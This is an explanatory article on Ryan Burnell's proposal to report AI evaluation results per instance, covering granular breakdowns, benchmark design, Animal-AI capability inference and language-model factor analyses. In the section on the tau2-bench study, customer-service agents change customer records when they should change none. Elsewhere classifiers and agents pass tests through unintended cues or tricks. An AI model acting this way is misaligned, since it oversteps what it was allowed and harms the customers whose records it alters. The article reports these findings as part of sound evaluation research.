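# Ryan Burnell's call to report granular, instance-level AI evaluation results

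## Who is Ryan Burnell, and what does the 2023 paper ask evaluators to publish?

Ryan Burnell is a cognitive psychologist who studies how to test artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, published in *Science* on 14 April 2023, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues argued that people who test an AI system should publish its average score, a breakdown of that score by kind of test case, and a record of what the system did on each case.

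Burnell came to AI from research on human memory. Burnell's curriculum vitae lists a first degree in psychology, with a minor in computer science, from Victoria University of Wellington (2016) and a doctorate in psychology from the University of Waikato (2021), both in New Zealand. For the doctoral thesis, *Empirical support for the adaptive and maladaptive functions of autobiographical memory* (2021), Burnell ran four sets of experiments on what people's memories of their own lives do for them. Burnell found that positive memories mostly helped while negative ones did both good and harm, and concluded that researchers need to measure the good and the harm separately.

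After a post at Imperial College London, Burnell worked from 2021 to 2023 at the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, on a project called RECOG-AI. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded it. The centre's project outline, *RECOG-AI*, describes a plan to start from capabilities that psychologists had already defined, such as object permanence, the understanding that a thing still exists when it is out of sight. The team would turn that capability into a skill, such as finding a reward behind an obstacle, and then write many tests of the skill with different surface details. Researchers would decide whether a system had the capability from its pattern of passes and failures across the whole set. An average score is no use for this because it doesn't preserve the pattern.

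Burnell then moved to the Alan Turing Institute in London, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Ryan Burnell* profile. Later in 2023, Burnell joined Google DeepMind to work on Google's Gemini models. A notice for a Cambridge seminar on 15 April 2026, Talks.cam's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, lists Burnell as a Staff Research Scientist in the Gemini evaluations team. The seminar was about a framework for scoring AI systems on ten separate cognitive abilities, which Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*.

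### How an evaluation produces a score

Most AI evaluations follow similar steps. Developers build or train a system, and an evaluator picks tasks relevant to the system's purpose. The tasks often come from a benchmark, a standard set that many groups use to compare systems. Each task consists of a number of instances. An instance is one test case, such as a single photograph, exam question or game level (psychologists call it an item). The evaluator scores the system's output for each instance. The simplest score is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, though some evaluators score speed, the quality of the output, or the total reward that a system collects in a game. The evaluator then combines the scores into an aggregate metric, one number that summarises many instances, usually percentage accuracy.

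Suppose that a carmaker tests a system that counts the people in photographs of a road. Here are six invented results.

| Photograph | Light | Distance to people | People present | System's count | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | 10 m | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | Day | 10 m | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Day | 40 m | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | Day | 40 m | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Night | 10 m | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | Night | 40 m | 1 | 0 | 0 |

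The system got five of the six photographs right, so its accuracy is 83%. Most published evaluations would report only that percentage instead of the whole table. Light and distance are instance features, which are recorded properties of an instance that may affect success. The last two columns give the instance-level results, which are the system's output and score on each instance. From the table, readers can see that the only failure came at night and at long range, which they could not learn from the accuracy alone.

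### A proposal with sixteen signatures

The *Science* article ran in the journal's Policy Forum, a section on what scientific results mean for policy. The publisher has told authors there that "opinion is acceptable but other views should be acknowledged", according to Ruhl, Posner and Ricketts in *Engaging policy in science writing*. The article reports no experiment of its own and is best read as a three-page proposal that relies on other people's findings for evidence. One finding is that a face classifier was right 90% of the time overall but wrong about a third of the time on darker-skinned women.

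Its authors came from several fields and from both universities and industry. They included Burnell's Cambridge colleagues, among them the psychologist Lucy Cheke, and José Hernández-Orallo of the Universitat Politècnica de València, who has written with Burnell on AI evaluation before and since. Joshua Tenenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Tomer Ullman of Harvard are cognitive scientists. Ellen Voorhees had retired from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Three authors worked for companies that the proposal would affect. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein was at Google, and Murray Shanahan and Joel Leibo were at DeepMind, which Google's parent company owned. Their participation did not commit their employers to anything, but it shows that the proposal had some support inside the industry.

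### The four guidelines

In their first guideline, Burnell and colleagues ask evaluators, wherever possible, to report performance separately for each value of the features that matter, a practice known as granular reporting. A feature matters if there is a hypothesis or evidence that it affects performance. For the road system, the report would give 100% by day (four out of four) and 50% by night (one out of two).

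Evaluators should also explain how they calculated any average they publish. The 83% figure weights every photograph equally, and because the set contains twice as many daylight photographs as night ones, daylight counts double. An evaluator who gave day and night equal weight would report 75% from the same six results, and both figures would be correct. A carmaker whose customers drive mostly after dark would want to know which weighting was used, and might reasonably prefer one that counts night more heavily than either of these does.

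Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that breakdowns create statistical problems. The night-time figure is based on only two photographs, so it would have been 100% instead of 50% if the system had got photograph 6 right. Dividing results into many small groups also makes it easy to find patterns that are not there. An evaluator who checks twenty irrelevant features at the usual 5% significance threshold should expect about one of them to look important by chance. Burnell and colleagues recommend using large and diverse sets of instances, correcting for the number of comparisons, and, where possible, deciding in advance which features matter.

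The second guideline covers benchmark design, where some of this trouble starts. Benchmarks should test specific capabilities, vary the important features systematically, and annotate each instance with those features. The invented table has only one photograph of a distant person at night, so the failure could come from the combination of darkness and distance, or from some oddity of that picture. A better benchmark might have fifty photographs for each of the four combinations of light and distance. If the system then failed on most of the distant night-time photographs and few of the others, the carmaker would know what to fix.

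Designers usually make a test set by splitting off a random part of a large dataset. Burnell and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee coverage. For example, if the people who took a dataset's photographs rarely drove at night, the test set will also be short of night-time photographs. They suggest that designers could generate instances with a computer program or search for instances that systems get wrong. Annotation is still slow, and choosing which features to annotate takes expertise, though statistical methods can help by identifying the features that best predict success.

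Under the third guideline, evaluators release everything they recorded for each system on each instance, in supplementary material or a public repository. This includes success or failure, response time and, where it exists, the trace, which is the record of the steps a system took. In the table, this means the last two columns, and the output column helps explain the score. The score of 0 on photograph 6 could mean that the system missed someone or that it counted a lamp post as a second person, which are very different faults for a car. The output shows that the system counted nobody.

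Released results also let outsiders compare systems on the same instances. Another system could also score 83% but fail on photograph 1, which shows two people ten metres away in broad daylight. Without the results, anyone who wanted to find this out would have to run both systems again, and Burnell and colleagues note that this keeps getting more expensive as systems and benchmarks grow. They add that researchers who train and test a system several times, on different splits of the data or with different settings, should ideally report each run separately, since an average over runs hides variation just as an average over instances does.

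The fourth guideline says evaluators should make available information about each test instance, including the correct answers and all the annotated features. These are the left-hand columns of the table. Without them, the road system's results would be a row of scores, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, which is hardly more useful than the 83%. With them, an outsider can redo the breakdown and challenge the answers. For example, if the one "person" in photograph 6 turned out to be a figure on a billboard, the benchmark would have marked a correct answer as wrong.

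An outsider might also want to study a feature that nobody had recorded, such as whether the people wore dark clothes, and would need the photographs to do so. The guideline mentions information about the instances but does not explicitly say that evaluators must publish the instances themselves. Elsewhere in the article, though, the authors say that results without annotations are still worth releasing as long as other researchers can obtain the test data. Making test data open risks contamination, in which test material ends up in the training data of later systems. Burnell (2023) mentioned this risk that July in a plain-language summary of the article for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

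### Who would have to act

Few researchers were doing any of this in 2023. Burnell and colleagues cite an analysis in which only 4% of papers at top AI venues fully reported their results. They attribute this mostly to incentives. Cleaning, documenting and maintaining a file of results brings little credit, and many researchers fear that others will find flaws in their systems or beat them to the next paper. In the University of Leeds press release *More transparency needed about merits of AI*, Burnell blamed a research culture built around beating the current best score, which he said had produced "a fixation on improving aggregate metrics".

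The article therefore names the people who could change the incentives. Policy Forum articles are often less specific. Ruhl and colleagues read all 220 published from 2011 to 2015 and found that fewer than 27% stated a specific position and said who should do what.

Most of the recommendations are for academic publishing. Reviewers and editors should ask for a breakdown when a paper lacks one. Conferences might relax page limits that leave no room for detail, and both journals and conferences could add instance-level results to their reporting rules. The authors suggest giving each set of results a unique identifier, so that others can cite it like a paper and researchers get credit for sharing. They also think the field needs to confront the harm that leaderboards and competitions may do to evaluation, though they do not say what should replace them.

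Funding agencies have the most influence of the groups listed, because they could make releasing results a condition of a grant. Burnell and colleagues ask less of companies, recommending that they consider adding guidelines on granularity and aggregation to their own reporting. Others could encourage companies to share instance-level results whenever they publish a preprint or press release about an evaluation. Burnell and colleagues also say policy-makers should consider granular analysis when writing safety standards. Their example is MINIMAR, a proposed reporting standard for medical AI, which could require developers to explain their aggregation decisions and break down performance by feature.

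The authors accept that privacy or practical constraints may prevent evaluators from releasing results. They expect such cases to be a minority, and point out that psychology and medicine have made progress on sharing data under much heavier privacy constraints. They don't list commercial secrecy as an exception, although it was already the most likely reason for a company to refuse. They also say that the right amount of detail depends on weighing the resources the analysis requires against the consequences if the system fails.

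### Burnell on companies, in 2023

Burnell discussed that subject two months later in an interview with the journalist Ben Dickson for VentureBeat. Burnell said that universities were moving in the right direction, since conferences and journals had begun to recommend or require that authors upload code and data, and credited Hugging Face and Meta with trying to follow good practice. Burnell saw the commercial market going the other way, as companies such as OpenAI turned from scientific research to product development. These companies believed that they had to keep how they built and trained their models secret to stay ahead, and Burnell said, "I don't think they are wrong about that."

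This concession covers only how companies make their models, and a file of test results like the table above contains nothing about that. Burnell worried that companies would become secretive about test results too. They would have an incentive to hide their models' failures and cherry-pick the evaluations that made them look capable and reliable. Burnell thought this was "potentially a very dangerous situation" because the models were so popular and useful for so many things.

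The example in the interview was GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. OpenAI had announced that it passed a simulated bar exam with a score in the top 10% of test takers, but had not said which questions it got wrong. Burnell argued that the percentile alone doesn't give a law firm enough information to decide whether to use the model. The firm might not want to rely on it if the questions it failed were important or of a kind that comes up often in practice.

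Burnell wanted to push hard for independent groups to get access to the models, so that someone other than the seller could test them, and called regulation "probably an important piece of the puzzle". This goes further than the *Science* article, which asks companies to share their own results and leaves the testing to them. By July Burnell had also taken a firmer position on sharing results, recommending in the summary for the Montreal institute that regulators and industry organisations create policies on it. The article had mentioned only encouragement.

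Melanie Mitchell, a co-author of the 2023 paper and a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, acknowledged in the institute's *Study rethinking how we report AI research* that new publication rules could not do everything, because so much AI development happens in industry. She suggested that the next step might be regulatory approval like that for medical products in the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration can require particular tests before a product goes on sale.

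## Why can an average score mislead?

Publishing results for each instance takes work, which is worthwhile only if averages mislead the people who rely on them. In their *Science* article, Burnell and colleagues give several reasons, of varying strength, to think that they do. Recent experiments have added others.

### Failures concentrated in one group

The article's leading example is a face classifier that labels photographs as male or female with 90% accuracy. It misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women but only 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) audited products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The article's three figures match the audit's results for Face++. Burnell's summary for the Montreal institute instead gives 34.7%, which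 is IBM's error rate on darker-skinned women.

*Gender Shades* gives these error rates for Face++:

| | Women | Men | Women and men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker skin | 34.5% | 0.7% | 16.5% |
| Lighter skin | 6.0% | 0.8% | 4.7% |
| Everyone | 21.3% | 0.7% | 10.0% |

A breakdown by skin type alone would have given an error rate of 16.5% for darker-skinned people, which fits neither the men nor the women in that group. The classifier did as well on darker-skinned men as on anyone, but its error rate on darker-skinned women was about twice the 16.5% figure. Each number in a breakdown is itself an average, so a breakdown can mislead in the same way if it leaves out a relevant feature.

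The published numbers are also slightly inconsistent. The totals imply an error rate of between 9% and 10% for lighter-skinned women, but the table lists 6.0%. Anyone with the result for each photograph could work out which number is wrong.

*Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) found the same pattern in a different set of photographs, where Amazon's and Microsoft's products and an open-source classifier were all least accurate on African-American women. The cause is less clear. Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether poor photographs were to blame by looking at South Africa alone, where image quality was consistent, and Face++ still misclassified 36.0% of darker-skinned women. But they warned that skin colour might be standing in for something else, such as face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data. *Understanding Fairness of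 Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) describes a later experiment in which skin type itself had a minimal effect on the classifiers' decisions. Face++ could see from the breakdown where its product failed, but its engineers would have needed further experiments to learn what to fix.

Failures can cluster by situation as well as by person. In *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*, Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025) re-examined seven programs that outline instruments in surgical videos. The score measures how much a program's outline overlaps the correct one, from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Performance looked stable in the overall scores, but in frames where instruments crossed, the median score fell by 0.34, and one program's fell by 0.52. Only 260 of the 2,231 frames were like this, so they had little influence on the overall scores.

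### The same ability, a different score

Burnell and colleagues' second argument is that an average depends on the instances in the test as well as on the system. They write that the face classifier's accuracy "would skyrocket" on a test with only light-skinned faces, although its ability would be the same. "Skyrocket" overstates the gain, since Face++ scored 95.3% on lighter-skinned people, about five points above its overall score. But accuracy would rise, and real benchmarks were skewed toward lighter-skinned faces. In IJB-A, an older face benchmark, 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women and 59.4% were lighter-skinned men. With the same error rates and that mix of people, Face++ would have scored about 96%.

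*Not a Number*, a 2022 paper by Burnell, Burden and colleagues, gives a more extreme case. Suppose that an agent, a program that acts in a simulated world, has to find its way to a reward and succeeds in 50 of 100 trials. The evaluator then adds 1,000 easy trials in which the reward is directly in front of the agent. If the agent passes all of these, its score rises from 50% to 95.5% (1,050 of 1,100 trials), even though it is no better at finding its way.

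The 95.5% average is still useful if the test instances are a random sample of the situations in which people will use the system, because it is then a good estimate of how often the system will succeed. An insurer might want that number. It misleads when someone treats it as a measure of ability or applies it where the mix of situations is different. Breaking the score down only partly helps, because the result for "hard trials" depends on which hard trials the evaluator chose. *Not a Number* makes this point against tests that report scores by category, then relates success to measured features such as the distance to the reward.

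Burnell criticised GPT-4's bar exam result in the VentureBeat interview. A place in the top 10% depends on the other candidates as well as the questions, so the same answers would rank higher among weaker candidates. Burnell did not deny that such a system could be useful in legal work.

### Weights that nobody chose

An evaluator who combines several tasks into one score has to choose how to weight them, as with the day and night photographs. Burnell and colleagues give the example of BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. Its leaderboard gives a task about understanding sports the same weight as one about causal reasoning. Equal weights might be right for some purpose, but Burnell and colleagues complain that evaluators seldom think about the choice or explain it.

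The way scores are combined can change which program ranks first. A surgical competition had ranked ten programs by how well they did on their worst frames. Reinke and colleagues combined the same scores in five other ways. One of these gave each operation equal weight, so that long operations no longer counted for more. A different program came first in 80% of the new rankings. Readers usually can't check for this. Of 46 papers on surgical AI from a leading 2023 conference, 66% did not say clearly how they had combined their scores.

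If evaluators follow the first of the four guidelines and explain their weights, readers can at least object to them. The guidelines do not specify which weights are right. A hospital that can buy only one program still has to reduce the results to a single choice, and it may need different weights from another hospital.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons, and unusual mistakes

Researchers call a system a "Clever Hans" if it succeeds by using a cue that its designers never intended. Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the questioner's body language. Burnell and colleagues describe an image classifier that was excellent at recognising ships and horses in its test. It had learned to rely on backgrounds and on watermarks that named the picture's source, and neither cue would be reliable elsewhere.

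Burnell and his co-authors present the system that relied on a watermark to recognize horses as a case for instance-level analysis. The example does support such analysis, but a file of instance-level scores would not be enough to reveal the problem, because a watermarked horse that the system labels "horse" gets a 1 like any other correctly labeled picture. An analyst has to suspect the watermark, note which pictures carry one, and compare the two groups.

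Another of their examples is a breast-screening system that did better overall than six radiologists. According to Burnell and colleagues, it also missed several cancers that all six had found, and its developers could not easily explain why. A hospital deciding whether to use the system alongside its radiologists would need to know whether they miss the same cancers. If a radiologist and an AI system each find 80 of 100 cancers, together they find all 100 if they miss entirely different ones, but only 80 if they miss the same ones. Both score 80% in either case, so the hospital would need the results for each patient to know how many cancers they would find together.

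### Changes that cancel out

An average can also stay the same while results on individual questions change. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) asked eight language models each benchmark question 20 times as written and 20 times with a long string of meaningless made-up words in front. The added words did not change the overall accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. But on the tenth of questions where its success rate dropped most, the rate fell by about 20 points, after a correction for chance, and gains on other questions offset the loss.

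*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) summarised these data across 32 pairings of a model with a benchmark. The median net change in accuracy was 0.0068, or less than one percentage point, while the median instance-level change was 0.0678, or almost seven points. The net change can be smaller because gains on some questions offset losses on others. If a model's success rate rises by 0.20 on one of two questions and falls by 0.20 on the other, the net change is zero, but the average size of the change is 0.20.

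The 0.0678 is too high because it includes luck. A model that gets a question right half the time might get 9 right in one batch of 20 and 12 in the next, and that difference would be counted as a real change. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much of the movement was luck and subtracted it. The median of their 32 corrected values is about 0.040, still almost six times the net change. Reynolds also warns that the 32 pairings share questions and related models, so they amount to one dataset rather than 32 separate confirmations.

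These results are awkward for Burnell's proposal as well as for averages. The questions that changed were different for each model (on MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between models was zero), and ambiguous questions were no more likely to change than clear ones. An evaluator who wanted to report the problem by feature would not know which feature to use. Publishing one pass or fail for each question would not help either, because the changes show up only when someone asks the same question many times, which is expensive.

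Reynolds adds that a stable model can still be unsafe. If a model fails the same ten questions with and without the padding, neither measure would show a problem, because its results on those questions haven't changed.

### Rates without causes

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 customer-service conversations on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which a language model deals with simulated customers of an airline or a shop and can change their records. In 11.1% of conversations without added safeguards, the agents changed a record when they should have changed none. The rate was 19.3% for the airline and 0.8% for the shop, possibly because far more of the airline tasks called for a refusal. The 11.1% average therefore depends as much on the mix of tasks as on the agents.

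Im then added an automatic checker that could reject a proposed change and, after repeated rejections, end the conversation. With GPT-4.1 as the shop's agent, the checker seemed to do harm. In 17 matched pairs of conversations, the agent succeeded without the checker and failed with it, while the reverse happened in only 4 pairs. Im couldn't tell why from the success rates, so Im read the traces. In one conversation, the checker kept rejecting a valid change to an order on the grounds that nobody had confirmed the order's status. The status was 950 characters into the record, but the software passed only the first 800 characters to the checker. In another, the checker didn't receive the messages in which the customer had proved their identity.

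A developer could fix both faults quickly, but they may not explain the 17 failures. Im traced the fault in only two conversations and did not measure how much of the difference it caused. The difference was also no longer statistically significant after correcting for the study's eight comparisons.

### What averages do well, and what slicing costs

Burnell acknowledges that averages are useful. He told VentureBeat that data from dozens of tasks, with perhaps thousands of instances in each, are hard to interpret and communicate, and that one number lets readers, reviewers and customers understand the result quickly. The *Science* article asks for breakdowns "instead of, or alongside" averages.

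Averages are also less noisy than scores on small slices of the data. If a system gets 80% of 1,000 instances right, the 95% margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points either way. If those instances are split into 20 slices of 50, the margin for a slice at 80% is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or about 11 points. A slice where the system scored 74% may therefore be no harder for it than one where it scored 86%.

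Testing more slices also raises the chance of a false alarm. Across 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, when no real differences exist. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by 20 and test each slice at 0.25%. This brings the chance of any false alarm back to about 5% but widens the margin on each slice from 11 points to 17. Even without the correction, the evaluator would need 20,000 instances in total to get every slice back to the original margin of 2.5 points.

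These calculations assume that the instances are independent, but often they are not. Neighbouring frames in a surgical video are nearly identical, so 50 of them hold much less information than one frame from each of 50 operations. When Reinke and colleagues accounted for this, the margins of error became 2 to 13 times wider.

None of this casts doubt on the *Gender Shades* result. About 270 of the 1,270 people were darker-skinned women, so the 34.5% error rate for them has a margin of roughly 6 points, while the gap between their error rate and that of lighter-skinned men was almost 34 points. Buolamwini and Gebru had also chosen their two features in advance and built a set of photographs to test them. Slicing works well for finding large failures in groups that someone already had reason to examine, but much less well for small differences or rare situations with only a handful of instances.

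The remedies in the *Science* article, such as larger test sets and features named in advance, work best on large failures. On one spatial-reasoning benchmark that deliberately varied its features, systems did much worse on problems about boundaries than on problems about "top" and "bottom". But naming features in advance can reveal only the failures that somebody suspected. Burnell and colleagues also suggest a statistical search for predictive features, which could find other failures but brings back the false alarms.

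Releasing instance-level results could make false findings more common. If fifty research groups each test a few features on the same public file, each can correct for its own comparisons, but nobody corrects for all of them together, and the groups that find something are the most likely to publish. The usual safeguard is to check a surprising pattern on new instances, which the benchmark's designers must have held back or be able to generate.

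## How do instance-level results show what a system can do?

After an evaluator releases instance-level results, someone still has to work out what they show about the system's abilities. Burnell and colleagues worked on this problem before the *Science* article, in *Not a Number* (2022). The paper re-analysed the Animal-AI Olympics, a 2019 competition in which developers entered agents that search a simulated 3D arena for rewards. An agent receives its view as pixels and can move forwards or backwards, or turn left or right. The organisers adapted almost all of the tests from experiments on animals.

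### Grids of success and failure

Burnell and colleagues took 68 agents and 99 of the simplest tests, in which the agent only had to reach a reward in an open arena. On theoretical grounds, they expected three features to affect success: the reward's size, its distance, and whether it was in front of the agent or behind. They expected the reward's colour and whether it was on the left or the right to make no difference to a capable agent. They then annotated every test by hand.

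Across all the agents, success was slightly less common when the reward was distant (a correlation of −0.20), behind the agent (−0.19) or small (−0.13). Colour (−0.08) and side (0.02) mattered less, as expected. All of these correlations are weak, and the effects of distance and being behind the agent are hard to separate because rewards behind the agent tended to be further away.

Averaging over agents can mislead too. Side made almost no difference overall, yet an agent called Sparklemotion did much better with rewards on one side than on the other. (The main text gives the left as its better side, and the appendix gives the right.)

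To see how features combine, Burnell and colleagues plotted each agent's success rate on a grid of reward size against distance. Sparklemotion and another agent, Juohmaru, had similar success rates overall. Juohmaru did well when rewards were large and close and worse elsewhere, while Sparklemotion's successes were scattered over the whole grid. Juohmaru would be the safer choice for someone who could use it only where rewards are large and close.

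The grid also gives a measure of capability, the mean of the success rates in all cells with at least one test. Here is an example with an invented agent and 70 tests.

| | Close reward | Distant reward |
|---|---|---|
| Large reward | 36 of 40 (90%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Small reward | 6 of 10 (60%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |

The agent passed 49 of the 70 tests, so its success rate is 70%. Its capability score is the mean of the four percentages, 55%. If the evaluator adds 100 tests with large, close rewards and the agent passes 90 of them, the success rate rises to 82% but the capability score stays at 55%.

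This solves the problem of padding a test with easy instances, but the score is still an average that depends on where the evaluator draws the lines between cells. Suppose the evaluator splits "close" into "very close" and "fairly close" for large rewards, and the agent passes 90% of both. There are now five cells, and the score rises to 62% without any new tests. The average also gives a cell with one test the same weight as a cell with forty.

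Across the 68 agents, the new capability measure and plain success rate had a correlation of 0.96, so ranking the agents by either would have given nearly the same order. Burnell and colleagues expected this and argued that the two measures would differ more if the mix of tests changed. That follows from how the measures are calculated, but they did not demonstrate it with a second set of tests.

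### Predicting the next result

A better reason to record features is that they might help predict what an agent will do next. Burnell and colleagues set aside a quarter of the results and tried to predict them from the rest. Their best predictions came from a decision tree, a program that sorts cases through a series of tests on their features.

| Basis of the forecast | Wrong forecasts | Mean squared error |
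|---|---|---|
| Always predict success | 45.3% | 0.453 |
| Average of all agents | 48.0% | 0.248 |
| Each agent's own average | 33.6% | 0.176 |
| Agent's identity and three relevant features | 20.6% | 0.154 |
| Agent's identity and all features | 19.7% | 0.148 |

Size, distance and front-or-behind did almost as well as the full set, which suggests that Burnell and colleagues had picked the right three.

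The drop from 33.6% to 20.6% probably exaggerates the benefit, though. Burnell and colleagues note that some of their forecasts may involve chance, and judging by the figures, those based on averages seem to have done so. If an agent passes 70% of its tests, a forecaster who always predicts a pass will be wrong 30% of the time, while one who predicts a pass on a random 70% of the tests will be wrong 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Such random guessing would explain why forecasts based on the average of all agents did worse than always predicting success.

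Squared error is a fairer comparison because it scores the probability itself. A forecast of 0.7 has a squared error of 0.09 if the agent passes and 0.49 if it fails. The three features reduced this error by about an eighth. The forecasts covered tests from the same competition, so they don't show how well the method would work in a new setting.

Burnell and colleagues used simple tests because most agents did poorly on anything harder. They acknowledge that annotating a large benchmark would take a lot of work unless evaluators could automate it or hire many people to do it. A grid can show only two features at a time, so it might not show that rain matters only in fog and heavy traffic. The tests also covered distances unevenly, with most rewards 20 to 35 units away and none 5 to 10 or 45 to 50 units away.

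### Working backwards to abilities

A grid shows where an agent fails but not always why. If a reward rolls behind a wall and the agent doesn't fetch it, the agent may lack object permanence, may have forgotten which wall it was, or may be unable to get round the wall. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023), by Burden, Voudouris, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a way to separate these explanations. If the same agent passes other tests that need good memory and difficult navigation, it probably lacks object permanence.

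The method needs a model of how abilities and features produce a result. For simple tests from the Animal-AI Olympics, the model was roughly:

chance of success = f(navigation ability − difficulty of the route + side bias) × f(visual ability − smallness of the reward)

The function f turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and a further term allows for noise. The two probabilities are multiplied because neither ability can make up for the other, so an agent with a 90% chance of managing the route and a 50% chance of seeing the reward has a 45% chance of success. A computer then estimates the abilities that would best explain the agent's results, with a margin of uncertainty for each.

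Burden and colleagues applied this to the same number of competition agents, 68, on 69 tests. They put Juohmaru's navigation ability at 2.50 ± 1.08 on a scale that ends at 5.3, and Sparklemotion's at 0.40 ± 0.38. Juohmaru passed 54% of these tests and Sparklemotion 36%, so they were less evenly matched than *Not a Number* had suggested.

Nobody knows the true abilities of a competition agent, so the researchers also ran a blind test. One team invented 30 agents with chosen abilities and simulated their results on a set of object-permanence tests. The other team tried to infer each agent's abilities from the results alone. It described about 75% of the agents correctly and was especially good at spotting those with a single weakness. It missed the "fraudsters", agents that used a trick such as going to the place where the reward was last visible. It also misjudged an agent that could find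 hidden objects only when they were under cups, because the team's model did not include the type of task. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error in estimating object permanence was 0.28 for all the agents, but 0.13 for the 13 built only from features in the model.

The method can find abilities and weaknesses that its designers thought to include. It also predicted new results better than averages did, most clearly for agents that neither passed nor failed nearly everything. But it requires detailed knowledge of the task and a carefully varied set of tests, which few AI benchmarks provide.

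### How many abilities do language models have?

Burden and colleagues chose to estimate each agent's abilities from its own results. The alternative is factor analysis, which psychologists use to find abilities by comparing many test-takers. If people who do well on one task also tend to do well on another, the two tasks may draw on a common ability, or factor. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) applied factor analysis to the published scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large collection of tests.

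Three factors accounted for 82% of the variation in scores. Burnell and colleagues interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning, and language modelling, which is the ability to predict the next piece of a text. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at language modelling, a trade-off that one overall score would not have shown.

The evidence for exactly three factors is weak. The model fitted the data poorly (its comparative fit index was 0.70, where researchers usually want at least 0.90), which Burnell and colleagues attributed to the small sample. A second, Bayesian analysis found much the same three factors, but it used the same data. Seventeen of the 29 models also came from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere. The study shows the value of publishing detailed results, but it isn't an instance-level analysis because it used one score per model for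 each task.

Later researchers have not agreed on how many factors there are. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) describes a similar analysis of 156 models on ten popular benchmarks, in which a single factor explained 75% of the variation. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) presents a four-factor model. These studies used different tests, and Burnell and colleagues had warned that the factors depend on the tasks included. Ten similar benchmarks may produce a single factor because they don't test other abilities.

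Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, raises the more serious objection that a factor that looks like an ability may mostly measure model size, because bigger models do better on nearly everything. In Burnell's data, size correlated with all three factors, at 0.70 for comprehension, 0.51 for reasoning and 0.49 for language modelling. Kearns's statistical model, which treats size as one influence on ability, predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than a method based on computed "capability" scores. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) also uses factor analysis, but treats the analogy with human testing as mathematical rather than cognitive. On that view, a factor is a useful summary of which scores rise together, and calling it "reasoning" needs further evidence.

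### Ten faculties and a human yardstick

At Google DeepMind, Burnell took the list of abilities from psychology instead of deriving it from scores. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell and colleagues assess progress toward artificial general intelligence by asking how far a system matches the range of human cognitive abilities. Eight of the ten faculties they list are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

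In the first of three stages, an evaluator would test the system on many tasks for each faculty, using held-out tests and an independent audit. The tasks should vary in format and in how hard people find them.

In the second stage, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, which is a more demanding comparison than a handful of colleagues or the people who took a particular exam.

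The third stage produces a cognitive profile, which gives the percentage of people in the sample whom the system outperforms on each faculty. A system that beats 620 of 1,000 people on the attention tasks would be at the 62nd percentile for attention. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that falls below the median on even one faculty to struggle with at least some real-world work. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would match almost anyone in the sample, though the researchers would want further checks before drawing conclusions.

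Burnell and his colleagues name three main sources of uncertainty about what a system can do. The tasks may be poor or too similar, they may fail to isolate the ability they are meant to test, and the system may give different answers when asked the same question again.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), co-authored by Burnell, measured the effect of this last problem. It has 544 elementary questions in families of four close variants, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on single attempts, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently on all four variants and across repeated attempts. A breakdown of the errors is more useful to a developer than that average. Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers across the 18 models tested. The most common kinds were misjudging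 a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%), according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*.

### What the Kaggle competition produced

The cognitive framework included three example profiles of hypothetical systems. Evaluators could not yet profile real systems because several faculties lacked good tests. Burnell and colleagues therefore launched a competition on Kaggle, Google's data-science platform, with $200,000 in prizes for tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The competition ran from 17 March to 16 April 2026.

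Turn Bench, a set of simple strategy games, won a prize in the executive-functions track. Its co-author describes it in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. In one game, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically, and the goal changes partway through. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Haiku spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this had been "a critical mistake" but kept building. The final score would show only a loss, but the trace shows that the model identified the problem and failed to change course, which is close to what a test of executive functions should detect.

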